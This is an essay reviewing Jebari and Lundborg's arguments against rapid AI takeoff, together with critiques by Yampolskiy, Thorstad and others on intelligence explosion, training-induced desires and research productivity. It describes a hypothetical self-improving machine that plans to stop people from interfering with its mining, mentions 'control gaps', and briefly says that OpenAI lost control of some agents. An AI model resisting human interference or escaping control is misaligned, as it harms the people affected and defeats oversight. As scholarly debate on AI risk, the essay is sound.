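The paper has had little discussion in print. Nobody seems to have published a reply devoted to it, and the most direct response seems to be one long sentence by the editors of the journal issue it appeared in. The most useful criticism therefore comes from people who were writing about something else. The lack of discussion doesn't show whether the argument is sound.

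The issue grew out of a two-month research programme on existential risk in Gothenburg in 2017. Häggström and Rhodes write that if Jebari and Lundborg are right, the apocalyptic AI scenarios in three other articles in the issue, by Phil Torres, James Miller and Häggström himself, may be less likely. Häggström's article assumes that a superintelligence already exists and that the future depends on its goals. Jebari and Lundborg's argument would make that topic less urgent, and Häggström didn't say whether he accepted it.

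Anders Sandberg's article in the same issue is also relevant to the argument, although the editors don't connect the two. Sandberg warns that much faster computation could lead to "control gaps" and hasty decisions. If so, a machine could cause trouble just by acting quickly, even for an organisation with far more techne.

Surveys of scepticism about AI risk discuss the paper's conclusion more than its reasoning. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists the objection that takeoff will probably be slow enough to leave time to prepare. He takes it from a 2008 debate between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, not from Jebari and Lundborg. He replies that nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. His reply does not answer the techne argument, which gives a reason to think one speed more likely than another, but it does count against the advice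 to work only on strategies that assume control is possible.

In a later survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (2023), Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy add that a soft takeoff might last only ten or twenty years, which they consider short given how much of society it would affect. They compare waiting for trouble to buying a fire extinguisher when the house is already on fire. But Jebari and Lundborg don't recommend waiting, and they want people to work on control.

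### A second paper, on what machines want

Jebari and Lundborg returned to Bostrom in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, which appeared as a preprint in December 2019 and in the journal *AI & Society* in 2020. They asked whether a program built for one task could turn itself into a general agent, one able to act in many different kinds of situation. This second paper addresses a question that the techne argument leaves open, because a slow transition would still be dangerous if machines ended up with bad goals.

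Jebari and Lundborg discuss machines in terms of beliefs and desires without implying consciousness. A thermostat has a "desire" in their sense if describing it that way helps predict what it does.

Someone who believes it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but no observation could confirm or refute a wish for rain. Jebari and Lundborg infer from this that an agent can form new beliefs by observing the world, but that a new desire has to come from an existing desire or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.

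Jebari and Lundborg call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in a variety of situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive. Combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, it leads to a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has only the desire to get the pieces on a digital chessboard into a winning position. This can produce a desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but not a desire to make paper clips, or even to find someone to play against. They conclude that a desire can never produce one more productive than itself, so a specialised machine that improves itself only gets better at its speciality.

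Jebari and Lundborg accept that one kind of machine would be dangerous. Suppose engineers build a machine with little intelligence and a desire to produce pig iron from iron ore. As it improves itself, it learns that there is ore under people's homes and that people resent being moved, and it starts planning to stop them from interfering. Jebari and Lundborg reply that this machine was a general agent from the beginning, much like a dog, and that nobody is likely to build one by mistake. A great deal depends on that last claim, but they don't defend it at length.

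The two papers don't depend on each other, and they use different terms. "Intelligence" in the second has its broad sense, which is close to "techne" in the first.

### Can training create a desire?

Critics of the second paper objected online that training gives programs desires they didn't have before. A program that hasn't learned to play the video game StarCraft has no desires about the game. After training it has some, and it can't have derived them from earlier desires, because it had none. The training algorithm adjusted the program until it played to win. In a varied enough environment, the same process might produce desires that apply in many situations.

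Jebari and Lundborg could answer that a training algorithm is an outside influence, which their argument allows. But then the argument gives no reason to doubt that a general agent could emerge from training, which is how developers make most modern AI systems. It also doesn't address Bostrom's worry, in the sentence they quote, about agent-like behaviour emerging from "powerful search processes". Those have more in common with a training algorithm than with a finished chess program.

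The critics also found the definition of intelligence too permissive. Jebari and Lundborg call AlphaZero superintelligent with regard to its one goal because it achieves that goal better than any human. By that standard, a rock with the goal of doing nothing would be superintelligent, since people eventually get hungry or bored. The first paper's term, "techne", avoids this problem because a rock has no general ability to solve problems.

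Jebari and Lundborg don't seem to have answered these objections in print. Neither objection affects the techne argument, but the second paper's reassurance is less convincing now. They thought people could realistically limit the creation of general agents, but by 2026 companies were deliberately building AI agents for a wide range of tasks, including the agents that OpenAI lost control of.

On his staff page at the Institute for Futures Studies, Karim Jebari writes that part of his work on a current project led by Eva Erman concerns implicit assumptions in the discourse on artificial superintelligence.

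### Thorstad and the cost of progress

The Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad doesn't cite Jebari and Lundborg in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), a better-known attack on the idea of an intelligence explosion. Luuk doesn't include them either when he lists Thorstad and others among the idea's philosophical critics, although his distinction between intelligence, knowledge and control is close to theirs.

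Thorstad argues that an intelligence explosion would need extraordinarily fast growth over a long period, and that its advocates haven't produced strong enough evidence for it. He compares research to fishing in a pond that isn't restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The semiconductor industry kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but it needed far more labour and capital to do so because its research productivity fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

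For his illustrative curve, Bostrom assumes that roughly constant effort doubled capability every 18 months. Thorstad replies that effort rose steeply, and concludes that hardware recalcitrance was rising.

The hardware figures don't support that conclusion by themselves. Bostrom's recalcitrance is the effort needed for each extra unit of capability, not for each doubling, and later doublings add far more units. Doubling every two years for 43 years gives 21.5 doublings, a roughly three-million-fold increase. If effort rose 18-fold over the same period, effort per unit fell by a factor of about 165,000.

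Each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before, which compounds to roughly an 18-fold increase over 21.5 doublings. Suppose a machine does all the research and can supply twice as much effort after each doubling. Each doubling then takes 1.14/2, or 57 per cent, as long as the last. If the first takes a year, infinitely many fit into about 2.3 years. Without the extra 14 per cent they would fit into two years, so the rising effort needed for hardware research delays the explosion by only about four months.

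Thorstad's objection therefore relies on another of his claims, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. He cites Thompson and colleagues' survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

That would make a big difference. Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 1, gains one point with every doubling of its hardware, and supplies research effort in proportion to its intelligence. If the first doubling takes a year, the seventh takes about four months. But each doubling still requires 14 per cent more research effort than the last, and this requirement eventually grows faster than the machine's intelligence. The 30th doubling takes about 20 months and the 50th more than 14 years.

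Whether there is an explosion depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. In chess's Elo rating system, for example, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. If a program's rating rises steadily, its progress is therefore linear in points but exponential in odds. Jebari and Lundborg have the same problem when they compare how much people vary in intelligence and in techne, because the result depends on the scales used.

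Thorstad also wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure on which performance grows exponentially. METR's task length is now a candidate, though Ord's objection about perfect reliability still applies.

### Intelligence and the ability to design machines

Thorstad comes closest to the techne argument when he criticises the philosopher David Chalmers, who defended the intelligence explosion in 2010. Chalmers proposed that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he pointed out that Turing designed a computer while an average person would design nothing important, even though their design abilities differed relatively little.

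Thorstad objects that this confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, yet much less able to design a computer. Jebari and Lundborg could say that designing a computer takes techne, including knowledge of mathematical logic and access to people who can build electronic equipment. A machine that became more intelligent without gaining techne might be hardly any better at designing its successor.

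Chalmers could avoid the confusion by talking only about design ability. But Thorstad doubts that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, or that Turing's machines could design anything themselves. Anyone who expects an explosion in techne similarly needs evidence that a machine with more techne can build another with proportionately more, many times in a row.

The two arguments also overlap on equipment. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a program's component processes can run faster but the rest can't, the whole program can become at most ten times as fast. He expects similar bottlenecks in the mines, factories and power supplies that better hardware requires. Jebari and Lundborg count these as part of techne, and a machine can't get more of them just by thinking harder. But Thorstad's argument doesn't depend on how much people differ from one another, so it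 would still hold if Jebari and Lundborg were wrong about that.

Thorstad draws a different practical lesson from slow growth than Jebari and Lundborg, who want people to develop strategies for control. He suggests that if the danger is distant, it may be better to leave some of the work to later generations, who will know more and have more money. This makes sense only if the danger really is distant, and a slow takeoff could already have begun.

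### Would a weaker explosion be dangerous?

In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) respond to this criticism by defending a weaker version of the intelligence explosion hypothesis. They argue that it is much easier to defend than the strong version and nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also think that evidence from machine learning makes the strong growth assumptions plausible, which Thorstad denies.

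*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* is more sceptical about extreme takeoffs. Its author considers the most extreme ones highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change the capabilities of AI models in ways that matter for safety.

Jebari and Lundborg could agree with much of this. Without a figure for "prolonged", it's hard to tell whether they disagree with the modest version at all.

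There is a clearer disagreement about copying. When Kirk-Giannini shared *Rebooting the singularity* online, a commenter questioned its assumption that AI researchers are comparable to human ones and grow in number in proportion to computing power. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a talented engineer could retrain and work on different problems, whereas a company that hires people has to accept less talented ones as it grows. The commenter answered that a few copies would help, but a software company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would have all of that engineer's blind spots and nobody to point them out.

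The commenter's point supports Jebari and Lundborg's argument. A research group's techne may depend partly on its members knowing different things and disagreeing, and a developer can't reproduce those differences by running the same program a thousand times. The developer could train several different programs, but that would take more time and computing power than making copies.
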